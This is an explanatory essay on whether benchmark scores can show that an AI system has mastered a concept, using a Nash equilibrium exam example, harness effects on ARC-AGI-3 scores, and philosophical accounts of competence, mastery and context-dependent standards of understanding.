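# Can benchmark scores show that an AI system has mastered a concept?

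## The question and the terms it uses

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers of artificial intelligence run their systems on benchmarks and publish the results, usually as the number of correct answers out of the total. The claims people base on these results are often less clear. For example, when a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and then answers or continues text a user gives it) does well on a physics test, its maker or a journalist may say that it understands physics. That claim is about an ability that should extend to questions nobody has asked yet, while the result covers only the questions on the test.

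In an invented example, a company gives its language model 100 exam questions on Nash equilibrium, a central idea in game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's result depends on what the others do. The model answers 92 correctly, and the company announces that it has mastered Nash equilibrium. Because the concept has an exact definition, people can agree on which answers were correct and disagree only about what those answers show.

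### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. The idea goes back to the mathematician John Nash. In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950), he described a game as a group of players who each have a finite set of strategies, with a definite payment to each player for every combination of strategies.

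Suppose two shops, A and B, sell the same goods and each must choose a high or a low price. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | Shop B: high price | Shop B: low price |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A: high price** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Shop A: low price** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both shops charge the high price, either could earn 3 instead of 2 by cutting its price, so this is not an equilibrium. If only one shop has cut its price, the other earns nothing and would earn 1 by cutting too. If both charge the low price, a shop that raised its price alone would fall from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to change. Both charging the low price is therefore the only equilibrium, although both shops would earn more if they both charged the high price. A student who thought "equilibrium" meant the best result for everyone would wrongly pick the cell where both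 prices are high.

Some games have no equilibrium this simple. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. The equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails at random, with equal probability. Game theorists call a definite choice a pure strategy and a random choice with set probabilities a mixed strategy. Someone who can find only pure-strategy equilibria has learned part of the concept.

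### Items, scores, concepts and ascriptions

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. For example, the table of prices and the question "Which pairs of prices are Nash equilibria?" would together make one item. A score is the total the marking rule gives across all the items, here 92 out of 100. This total doesn't show which items a model got wrong. Suppose one model makes eight random errors, while another fails all eight questions on mixed strategies and gets everything else right. Both score 92, but only the second has an obvious gap in its understanding of the concept.

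*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept as a set of rules that describe objects. "Haiku" is a concept on this account because its rules separate haikus from other poems. Abraham Lincoln's birth year is a fact with no general rule attached, so one right answer shows that a person knows it. Someone who understands haikus should be able to define them, write them on arbitrary topics and tell whether any given poem is one, and no examiner could check every case. Nash equilibrium is also a concept, because its rule sorts the possible outcomes of endlessly many games, and any exam contains only a few of those games. Examiners partly decide where one concept ends and the next begins. Mancoridis and colleagues built a test around 32 concepts, nine of them from game theory, and counted pure and mixed Nash equilibrium as two.

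An ascription is a statement that credits a system with an ability, such as "the model has mastered Nash equilibrium", whereas "the model answered 92 questions correctly" reports an event. Concept mastery here means being able to use a concept correctly across the range of cases that the chosen standard demands. This definition is compatible with rival theories of what mastery consists in. Some of the disagreement over what models understand is about what people mean by their words. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) observe that researchers in different disciplines use "reasoning" and "understanding" in different senses, and that researchers who look at the same system can come to radically different conclusions because their background assumptions differ.

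### Competence and performance

The rest of the disagreement is about evidence, where a distinction from cognitive science is useful. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion, under particular conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the study of language. For example, a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

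Performance and competence can each occur without the other. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, introduce the distinction with two students taking an exam on Nash equilibrium. One cheats and performs well but may have no competence, while the other knows the material but panics and performs badly. Millière and Rathkopf then take up the objection that asking about a model's competence already treats it as a person. Textbooks often define competence as the knowledge behind a capacity, and the objection follows if only people have knowledge in the relevant sense.

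They respond by defining the terms without mentioning knowledge. Performance is the degree to which a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For the invented model, then, the question is whether its computations can find the equilibria of games under such conditions. One can ask this without first deciding whether the model knows or believes anything.

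The definition depends heavily on "ideal conditions", and it is unclear whether these include letting a model work out its answer in writing. Millière and Rathkopf would allow the writing. They compare the model to a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper, and they point out that the same model can go from failing a problem to solving it when it may generate a longer chain of intermediate steps. That seems right as far as it goes, but someone still has to decide which aids are fair for the ability in question, because the definition alone does not settle this. For example, a pocket calculator is fair in an exam on game theory but would defeat the purpose of one on mental arithmetic.

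Because competence is distinct from performance, a benchmark score is only what Millière and Buckner call defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), neither passing nor failing a single test proves whether a system has a capacity. Treating a pass as proof leads to anthropomorphism, which means attributing human abilities to a machine without enough evidence. The opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias, is to hold machines to human standards without good reason, or to refuse to count an ability because the machine exercises it differently from humans.

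According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against the first mistake. They question good results but accept bad ones. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the risk with a study by Lakretz and colleagues, which compared people with language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, where the verb must agree with a subject many words back. People did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen repeated the test and gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better.

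Results also depend on how the examiner asks the question. Hu and Frank, whose experiment Millière and Rathkopf also describe, tested in two ways whether models track grammar. They asked the models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probability that the model gave to each sentence. The models often appeared more competent when probabilities were compared. Answering a question about a sentence is an extra task, and a model that tracks grammar can still fail at it. Some of the eight wrong answers on the Nash equilibrium exam could have a similar cause, such as the model misreading a badly laid-out table.

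Bias can also affect how people judge a success. Suppose a network adds numbers by a general method that no person uses. Millière and Rathkopf argue that it is still competent at addition, because its method works on new sums. A network that looked up its answers in a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent. They judge competence by how far the method generalises, not by whether it resembles human thought.

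### Fair comparisons

Psychologists met these problems long before language models existed, because they study creatures that cannot explain themselves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on their experience to argue for "species-fair" comparisons. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tested infants without requiring them to use their hands, by showing them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants looked longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, which revealed a competence that their everyday behaviour had hidden.

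A fairer test does not always produce a better result. Chimpanzees brought up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts may be unsuited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Since vocal anatomy cannot explain that failure, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

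He recommends three adjustments when the creature under test is a machine, and takes his examples from image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat, too small for people to notice, can make a network label it a dog. When researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them grew until the cat looked doglike to people as well, at least at a glance.
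- Give people the machine's limits. Networks label some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one remembers that they must pick from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each. People recognise an object from a small piece of a picture down to a critical size and then suddenly fail, while networks seemed to get worse gradually. But researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. With pieces chosen to suit the networks, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

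Firestone also reports that nine image networks were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial. Human limits could not explain this gap, since people did better, and neither could the answer options, since people and networks had the same two. He considers this a deep difference between people and the networks of that period.

Opinions differ on how much unfair testing explains the apparent differences between people and machines. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (2021) leaves it open whether image networks lack human-like effects or only appear to because the tests are unfair. In *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, Kul and Wills (2026) put similar constraints on people and newer models. The models could match or beat people under conditions that suit machines, but had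 trouble with certain real-world categories unless they got further training or a set-up made for the task. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* also warns against scoring machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. For the invented model with eight errors, it would help to know how many errors a competent economist makes on the same exam before marking the model down.

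### How exams for people became tests for machines

Few people asked whether older AI systems had mastered anything. A supervised image classifier, for example, learns from labelled pictures to sort new ones. Mancoridis and colleagues note that nobody credits it with understanding vision, even when it does this well. If it sorts X-rays well in a test, its makers conclude that it will do well on similar X-rays, and they expect trouble if the pictures change, for instance because another hospital uses a different scanner.

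It was easier to interpret language models' scores generously, because these models take the exams that people take. Common benchmarks draw questions from school-leaving and medical exams, and leading models have matched or exceeded human results on various professional exams, as Millière and Buckner report. When a person passes a well-made exam in game theory, teachers and employers conclude that she understands Nash equilibrium, including in games that the exam left out. They may be tempted to conclude the same about a model that passes the exam.

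Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the conclusion is sound for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Examiners can therefore rely on what the paper calls a keystone set, a minimal set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. They argue that such questions are valid for language models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people, which has to be checked.

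Without that assumption, we can still learn the same sort of thing from the score as we did from the X-ray score. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. The invented company can therefore expect its model to score about 92 on a new exam of the same kind. Its customers probably want the model for something other than exams, perhaps to advise a shop on its prices.

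### From the score to the claim

Getting from "92 out of 100" to "has mastered the concept" takes several steps:

1. The company states exactly which system it tested, which concept it means and what it counts as mastery.
2. It chooses whose standard the claim has to meet, since a lecturer with first-year students and an economist who designs auctions may expect different things of someone who has "mastered" Nash equilibrium.
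3. It sets a passing mark under that standard and gives a reason why 92 is high enough.
4. It works out what 92 right answers support about games that were not in the exam.
5. It checks that an exam written for people also works as a test when a machine takes it.
6. It rules out other ways of reaching 92, such as contamination (the exam questions, or close copies, were in the model's training data) or a shortcut (some feature of the questions gave the answers away without any need for the concept).
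7. Anyone who wants to use the model for a particular job decides whether that job needs a test of its own.

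## State the claim: which system, which concept, what counts as mastery

A company that says "the model has mastered Nash equilibrium" has to explain what it means by "the model", "Nash equilibrium" and "mastered" before anyone can judge the claim. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a five-step procedure for such claims. The evaluator names the system, names the target (the thing the system supposedly understands) and chooses a notion of understanding. She then compares the claim with the evidence, narrows the claim if it goes beyond the evidence, and only then gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues don't defend any one theory of understanding.

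### Which system

Chen and colleagues describe systems at four levels. A base system is a general technique, such as language models as a class. A trained system is one particular model after training. An embedded system is a trained model together with resources it uses while working, such as web search or a person's hints. A distributed system is the model and its resources treated as a single unit, so that the understanding need not lie in any one part. Similarly, one can ask what the scientific community understands, rather than what any one scientist does.

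Suppose the company let its model write and run short programs during the exam. A few lines of code can find every pure-strategy equilibrium in a table by checking each cell. The score of 92 would then measure the model with a code interpreter, and a customer who uses the model without one should not expect the same result. The score is also weak evidence about language models in general, because the company tested only one. It can also be unclear which model was tested, because a commercial product that looks like one model may send different questions to different models.

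In September 2026, the choice of harness, the software that connects a model to a benchmark, changed a widely reported score by 37 percentage points. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

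The harnesses differed in how they handled the model's memory. A game takes many turns, and the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. Imagine an exam where the invigilator collects all rough paper after each question and leaves the student one page of notes, and then the same exam with the rough paper left on the desk. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

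| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different rows, so they differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. But effort mattered much less than memory. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

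So 62.7% is the score for Astra with its own notes as its only memory, and 99.9% is the score for Astra with the memory features OpenAI built for it. Both figures are sound, but people often left out which system each one was for. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits simply "Astra" with 99.9%. According to TNW, that figure then spread alongside a score of 7.8% for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large gain. OpenAI already knew how much the harness could matter. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about GPT-5.6 Sol and the same two memory features.

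Which figure tells us what Astra can do? In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) define a language model narrowly, as only the mathematical function that takes a list of words or word fragments and gives a score to each possible next one. They treat everything around it, including hidden instructions and the harness, as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects a vase. On this view, Astra was the same model in both tests. Harding and Sharadin add that a fair comparison between models should test each one in the conditions where it does best.

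The Standard harness, by contrast, gives every company's model the same minimal interface, because ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. For the narrower question of whether Astra can solve them at all, the 99.9% score seems the better evidence, since the Provider Adapter preserves the model's own work and supplies no knowledge of the games. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setup, where it could run code and wrote small programs for each game, such as a maze solver. ARC Prize regards those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

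Harding and Sharadin concede that their boundary is largely a convention. They recommend treating a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation, and they would count a model inside very elaborate software as a new model. The invented company may therefore choose its own boundary, as long as it states that boundary and uses the same one in the test and the advertisement.

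### Which concept

ARC Prize was also careful not to claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

Nash equilibrium has an exact definition, but the company could mean that its model can recite the definition, find pure-strategy equilibria in small tables, calculate mixed strategies, or handle games with many players. It could also mean recognising an equilibrium in a situation nobody has written out as a game, such as two supermarkets that both stay open all night because neither dares to close first. People can often do some of these things but not others. If every exam question showed two players and a table of payoffs, the score is direct evidence about two-player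 games in tables, and any wider claim needs further argument.

The type of question also affects which ability is being tested. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. An examiner could hand him vases to judge one at a time, or ask him to list the features that distinguish the real ones. Kevin might do well at one task and badly at the other, so a report that "Kevin can spot forgeries" should say which task he did. The company should likewise say whether its model solved games or wrote about them.

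### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

The word "mastered" is harder to define. Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways a benchmark score might relate to understanding. The score might constitute understanding, so that understanding a concept is just getting the answers right, or it might only be evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection.

They illustrate the difference with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP finds the distance in a table of observed falls. EQUATION calculates it from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On the same assessment, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real falls in LOOK-UP's table.

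Chen and colleagues then introduce two scientists who disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because she thinks benchmark performance at least partly constitutes understanding. Dr Decode regards performance as indirect evidence of understanding and chooses EQUATION, because it contains the relationship between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only a list. Running the same assessment again would not resolve their disagreement, since they already agree about the results.

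Suppose the table has entries only for whole numbers of seconds, and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry. So a person who thinks understanding is entirely a matter of performance can still prefer EQUATION, provided she counts performance on new cases. Dr Benchmark's real mistake may be to treat one set of questions as all the performance there is. EQUATION's 76% also suggests that a careful claim about it would be limited to objects that fall without much air resistance.

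One could build the same pair of systems for Nash equilibrium. One system would store every game from the published textbooks with its solution, and the other would check each cell of a payoff table for a player who would gain by switching strategies. If the second system could not handle mixed strategies, the first might well beat it on an exam with games from textbooks. Either kind of system could score 92 on such an exam.

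### Accounts of mastery

What mastery requires beyond a benchmark score depends partly on what a concept is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the three main views are that concepts are mental representations, abilities or abstract objects. Philosophers have developed very different accounts of concept mastery from these views, and a benchmark score matters more in some accounts than in others.

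**Correct use across cases.** Ludwig Wittgenstein identified the meaning of a word with its use in a language. Chen and colleagues describe how others extended this idea to understanding, so that a person understands "bottle" if she can use the word appropriately in different contexts, whatever is going on in her head. On this account, correct answers on a benchmark can partly constitute mastery, but they are only evidence of how the system would use the concept elsewhere. Researchers tend to treat scores as evidence of this kind, using a benchmark to credit a system with general reasoning, for example, rather than with an understanding of the particular problems in the benchmark.

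Ned Block challenged views like this with an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would use every word correctly, but Block thought it would have no intelligence. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally Blockheads, because they can memorise only a limited amount and produce text that was not in their training data. The account still fails if Block is right that perfect use could occur without any understanding. Jerry Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, rejects the idea that having a concept means being able to sort cases or draw certain inferences. For him it means being able to think about the things in question as such, so a score would be at most evidence that a system has the concept.

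**Free recombination.** Gareth Evans's generality constraint (1982), which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as influential, requires that a thinker be able to recombine a concept freely with other concepts. For example, someone who can think that an outcome is an equilibrium and that a law is unfair can also think that an equilibrium is unfair. Correct exam answers are evidence of this ability if the questions combine the concept with unfamiliar ones. A hundred questions about similar payoff tables would provide very little evidence. An exam could instead ask whether a new tax would destroy an equilibrium, or whether drivers who all keep to the left are in one.

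Millière and Buckner describe tests of a related capacity in language. For instance, researchers train a network on sentences in which a certain word appears only as the subject, then test it on sentences in which that word is the object. Standard networks of the kind behind language models were almost perfect at putting known words into familiar structures, but failed almost completely at structures missing from their training, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later work attributed some of these failures to quirks of the benchmark, and the networks improved considerably once researchers removed those quirks. These studies depend on tight control of the training data, which nobody has for a commercial model whose training data may include thousands of pages about game theory.

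**The right internal model.** Dr Decode thinks understanding depends on what a system has inside it. For Nash equilibrium, this might be a representation of the players, their options and their payoffs. A score is indirect evidence of such a representation, and researchers can also look for one directly by examining a network's internal workings. But a representation that has no effect on behaviour would be of little use. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and note that we might hesitate to say she understands the law. Millière and Buckner describe a requirement that deals with this case, under which an internal state represents a thing only if it both carries information about that thing and guides the system's behaviour. Under this requirement, even Dr Decode should count repeated failure under good conditions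 as evidence against mastery.

Some philosophers also require that a system acquired its ability through the right causal history. Chen and colleagues describe an image network that labels a photograph "class 949". On the historical view, this is a judgement about strawberries because people trained the network on photographs of strawberries. Chen and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. If it had talked to another, very similar Alex, it would have ended up in the same state, but we may still want to say that it understands only the Alex it has met. A benchmark score is almost irrelevant to this requirement, because systems with different histories can give identical answers.

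It is hard to see what this requirement would demand for Nash equilibrium, a mathematical property that cannot be photographed. Presumably the right history would be contact with people who use the term, and a model trained on economics textbooks has that contact at least indirectly. Chen and colleagues discuss subjective experience as another possible requirement. Requiring subjective experience is more plausible for love or grief than for game theory, and a score could not show that a system has it.

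In a case from Tyler Burge (1979), a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge argued that the man was thinking about arthritis all along, although he only partly understood what it was. He could do so because he belongs to a community that uses the word, and in which other people know its meaning better than he does. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, gives the similar example of water, a concept people arguably have because they interact with the stuff itself and defer to experts about what it is.

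The case shows that having a concept is different from mastering it. A model that calls the cell with two high prices a Nash equilibrium may, like the patient, have the concept but hold a false belief about it. So its eight wrong answers don't prove that it lacks the concept, and a model with far more wrong answers might have it too. But the company claimed mastery, which the patient did not have.

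It is also disputed whether a language model can have a concept in the way the patient does. Millière and Buckner describe Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a model's words can refer to things in the world because its training text connects it to people who used those words to refer. The argument requires the model to count as part of a linguistic community, which the next account gives a reason to doubt.

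Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, follows the philosopher Michael Dummett in holding that a concept both sorts things into categories and has a function in some practice. A person could divide final chess positions into wins and non-wins without error and still not know that players try to win. She would lack competence with the concept of winning, because in a normal game that concept leads players to avoid moves that would hurt their chances.

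Almotahari applies this to the concept of a true English sentence, whose function is to regulate what people assert. In a good conversation, speakers avoid falsehoods because they care about getting things right for the listener. He calls this attitude discursive respect and argues that anyone who receives it owes it in return. But we owe a chatbot no apology when we close the window mid-answer. He infers that chatbots have no discursive respect for us, then that they don't know how to regulate assertion, and finally that they lack competence with the concept of truth. If so, it is doubtful that they know what English sentences mean.

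Almotahari admits that one could reasonably prefer another theory of competence. His argument depends heavily on the step from respect to know-how. A reader may agree that we owe chatbots nothing and still think that a model could regulate its statements for truth without respecting anybody. The argument also applies poorly to Nash equilibrium, because people use that concept to predict and explain choices, and respect for a conversational partner has no obvious role in that. The chess example applies much better. A model might mark every equilibrium correctly in a table and then advise a shop to raise its prices without accounting for what its rival will do. Such a model can sort outcomes but does not use the concept for its purpose. On this account, a score on sorting questions is weak evidence of mastery, and a score on pricing advice would be stronger.

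### When a right answer shows an ability

The company probably means that its model has an ability, and few customers will care how the model acquired it. But a right answer may not come from that ability. Harding and Sharadin describe a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs the correct answer, 57, without adding the numbers.

To exclude such cases, they adapt an old analysis of human ability, which says that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. On their version, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across questions when it tries to do X. They count a model as trying to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X, which requires no will or intention.

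They also propose a two-part test for this. The output should change when the examiner alters the question in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when she alters only something irrelevant. A model that is really adding will give a new answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that is following the instruction to output 57 fails the first part, because it also outputs 57 for 24 + 34.

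The test works for the two shops from the opening section. A shop that charged the low price while its rival charged the high price earned 3. Suppose the examiner changes that payoff to 1 for both shops. Neither shop now gains by undercutting a rival that charges the high price, so both charging the high price becomes an equilibrium alongside both charging the low price. A model looking for equilibria should now report two. If the examiner only relabels the shops as airlines, the model's answer should not change.

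Harding and Sharadin build an evaluation procedure on this test. The examiner puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discards every output that was not an attempt at X, and calculates how often the model succeeded on the rest. Suppose 40 of the invented model's 92 right answers fail the test because the model repeats the textbook solution even after the payoffs have changed. The examiner discards those 40, and 52 of the remaining 60 answers are right, or 87%. That is not much lower than 92%, but it rests on far fewer answers, and Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence weakens as the number of attempts shrinks.

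They acknowledge several weaknesses in the test. Because it uses only behaviour, it can't separate two abilities that would produce the same behaviour in all conditions, and they suspect that "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to word statistics may be such a pair. The test also needs both relevant and irrelevant changes, but in a task like translation almost any change to the text is relevant. It can also be unclear how much rewording is enough to stop the model from relying on a memorised question. If behaviour doesn't settle which explanation is best, they think examiners may have to study the model's internal workings.

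Another problem arises with models that never try. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. If this training worked perfectly, a model would never attempt hate speech under any prompt, and we would naturally say that it had lost the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and then it still has the ability on this analysis. Philosophers discuss the same problem in people, such as a person who would dance well if she tried but cannot bring herself to try. Harding and Sharadin point to a possible repair: require that some action that leads to the result is practically available. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

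The procedure may also overstate the mastery of unreliable models. Suppose a model finds the equilibrium when the players are shops but misses it when they are airlines. Because the answer changed for an irrelevant reason, the examiner counts it as a failure to try and discards it. Most teachers would hold that inconsistency against a student who claimed to have mastered the concept. Anyone who uses the procedure should therefore publish the number of discarded answers alongside the success rate.

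The phrase "some set of background conditions" also means that one good set of conditions is enough to show that a model has an ability, while to show that it lacks the ability, an examiner would have to rule out all the conditions she hasn't tried. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra scored 62.7% but solved nearly all the remaining games once it could keep its reasoning, so the first score was not proof that it couldn't solve them.

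### Fitting the claim to the evidence

Once the evaluator has specified the system, what it is supposed to understand and what counts as understanding, they can check whether the evidence supports the claim. Chen and colleagues use the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, to show how evidence can fall short. A person who scores well plausibly also has relevant experience and can handle new cases. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could score in the top 10% without any experience of legal practice, and perhaps without being able to handle new cases. If legal understanding requires that experience and ability, the score alone does not show that GPT-4 has it.

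Suppose that, for the invented company, "mastery" means an ability, the model took the exam without tools, and every question showed two players and a table of payoffs. "Our model has mastered Nash equilibrium" is then too broad. The company could instead say, "This version of our model, without tools, usually finds the equilibria of two-player games when given the payoffs in a table." The model's 92 right answers are evidence of that ability, not the ability itself, because the claim also covers tables that were not in the exam. The company should also report how the model responds when someone changes the payoffs or renames the players.

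Chen and colleagues expect evaluators to go back and forth between the claim and the evidence. If the company wants to keep the wider claim, it can add three-player games and situations described in ordinary prose, then test again. In the fifth step, evaluators judge whether the system understands the target. For the narrow claim, they could reasonably conclude that it does if its answers survive those changes. Whether they can say "mastered" also depends on how much the claim's audience expects of someone who has mastered the concept.

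## Decide whose standard the claim must meet

Suppose a school needs someone to teach statistics for a term. Maya took two university courses in the subject, and she can explain what a standard deviation is and run the usual textbook tests. The head teacher tells a colleague, "Maya understands statistics", which seems true. A research institute, meanwhile, needs someone to analyse a drug trial in which a third of the patients dropped out. A manager there reads Maya's CV and says, "She doesn't understand statistics." That also seems true, although Maya's knowledge hasn't changed.

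Contextualists say the head teacher and the manager are both right, because the standard a claim must meet varies with its context. Invariantists say one standard holds in every context, so one of the two has said something false, even if it was sensible to say.

Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, points out that "understand" works in some ways like "tall". A girl who is tall for a twelve-year-old is much shorter than a basketball player who is tall for a point guard. Similarly, someone can understand a subject well for a high-school student or well for an expert. Understanding also comes in degrees, but this alone doesn't show that the standard changes with context. Temperature comes in degrees too, and the boiling point of water at sea level is fixed.

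### What the context changes

Morales Carbonell, in *Understanding Attribution*, distinguishes two ways the standard for understanding might vary with context. Context might set only how well a person must meet fixed conditions, such as accuracy, or it might also select the conditions. On the first view, a person *s* understands a subject in context *c* if *P*(*s*) ≥ *t*(*c*), where *P*(*s*) is the value of *s*'s grasp of the subject under the fixed conditions and *t*(*c*) is the threshold for that context. On the second view, the value also depends on the context, so the test becomes *P*(*s*, *c*) ≥ *t*(*c*). For example, one context might require only accurate judgements, while another requires judgements that are accurate and fit together. Morales Carbonell reserves the name "contextualism" for the second view, but both are contextualist in the broader sense that the standard varies.

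If customers differ only in the score they require, the invented company's exam can serve them all. A customer who needs 85 can accept the model, and one who needs 95 should reject it. If they need the model to work under different conditions, some will learn little from even a high score. A model could answer all 100 questions about two-player tables correctly and still be useless to someone who needs advice on a price war between five airlines.

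The philosopher Christoph Kelp argues that how much a person must know to understand a subject depends on the context. As Morales Carbonell describes it, Kelp's ideal is complete knowledge of the subject, with all its parts connected as well as possible. A person understands the subject in a context if she is close enough to this ideal to be likely to succeed at any task the context requires, given the necessary skills and decent conditions. Maya is close enough to teach the class but not to analyse the trial. The view suits her case because the two tasks have a natural order. A statistician who could analyse the trial would presumably know enough to teach the class. Language models may not fit such an order, since one might give good advice about airlines and then make mistakes on a homework sheet.

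A middle view keeps the conditions fixed but lets the context decide how much each one counts. Morales Carbonell illustrates it with a theory on which grasp has a scope (how much of the subject a person grasps) and an intensity (how firmly she grasps it). If *r* is the importance of scope, from 0 to 1, the overall value is *r* × scope + (1 − *r*) × intensity. Suppose model A handles few kinds of game but rarely makes mistakes, while model B handles many kinds less reliably:

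| | Scope | Intensity | Value if *r* = 0.2 | Value if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| **Model B** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

With a fixed threshold of 0.8, only A understands Nash equilibrium when scope counts for little, and only B does when scope counts for a lot. A context might also treat the conditions separately. *Explicating objectual understanding* (Baumberger 2019) rates understanding by how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts and how justified she is in holding it. Morales Carbonell quotes Baumberger as saying that the context can set a threshold for each of these, or one threshold for the combination, which lets strength in one make up for weakness in another.

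An invariantist can give each condition an adjustable weight. A condition with a weight of zero drops out, so one large formula could produce the same verdicts as a set of conditions that changes with context. Morales Carbonell objects that the formula would have to list every condition that could ever matter, and that checking all of them every time would be wasteful. The objection about waste is weak, because a formula can specify when a sentence is true without describing how anyone works it out. The objection about the list is stronger, because conditions that were rarely worth considering for people can matter for machines. For example, lecturers who set game theory exams for people rarely had reason to ask whether a student could still solve the pricing game after the shops became airlines, but it is sensible to ask this about a machine. Morales Carbonell also concedes that if the context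 determines which conditions the invariantist's formula uses, the two views may be equivalent.

Even for a calculation, what counts as understanding can depend on what the person wants from it. Morales Carbonell quotes the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, who says that people following an algorithm gain no relevant understanding if they want to visualise what is going on, but that if they only want a prediction, knowing the right tricks is, in a relevant sense, understanding. Students learn such a trick for finding Nash equilibria in a payoff table. They underline each player's best payoff against each choice the other player could make, and any cell with both payoffs underlined is a pure-strategy equilibrium. A student who knows only this can solve many tables but may not know how to explain to a shopkeeper why two rival shops end up poorer than they need to be.

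Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, goes further and argues that understanding requires the ability to manipulate a representation to satisfy whatever interests are salient in the context, even if the representation is inaccurate. By this standard, EQUATION, the imaginary system from the previous section that ignored air resistance, might understand falling objects adequately for someone who drops stones down a well, but would not for someone who designs parachutes.

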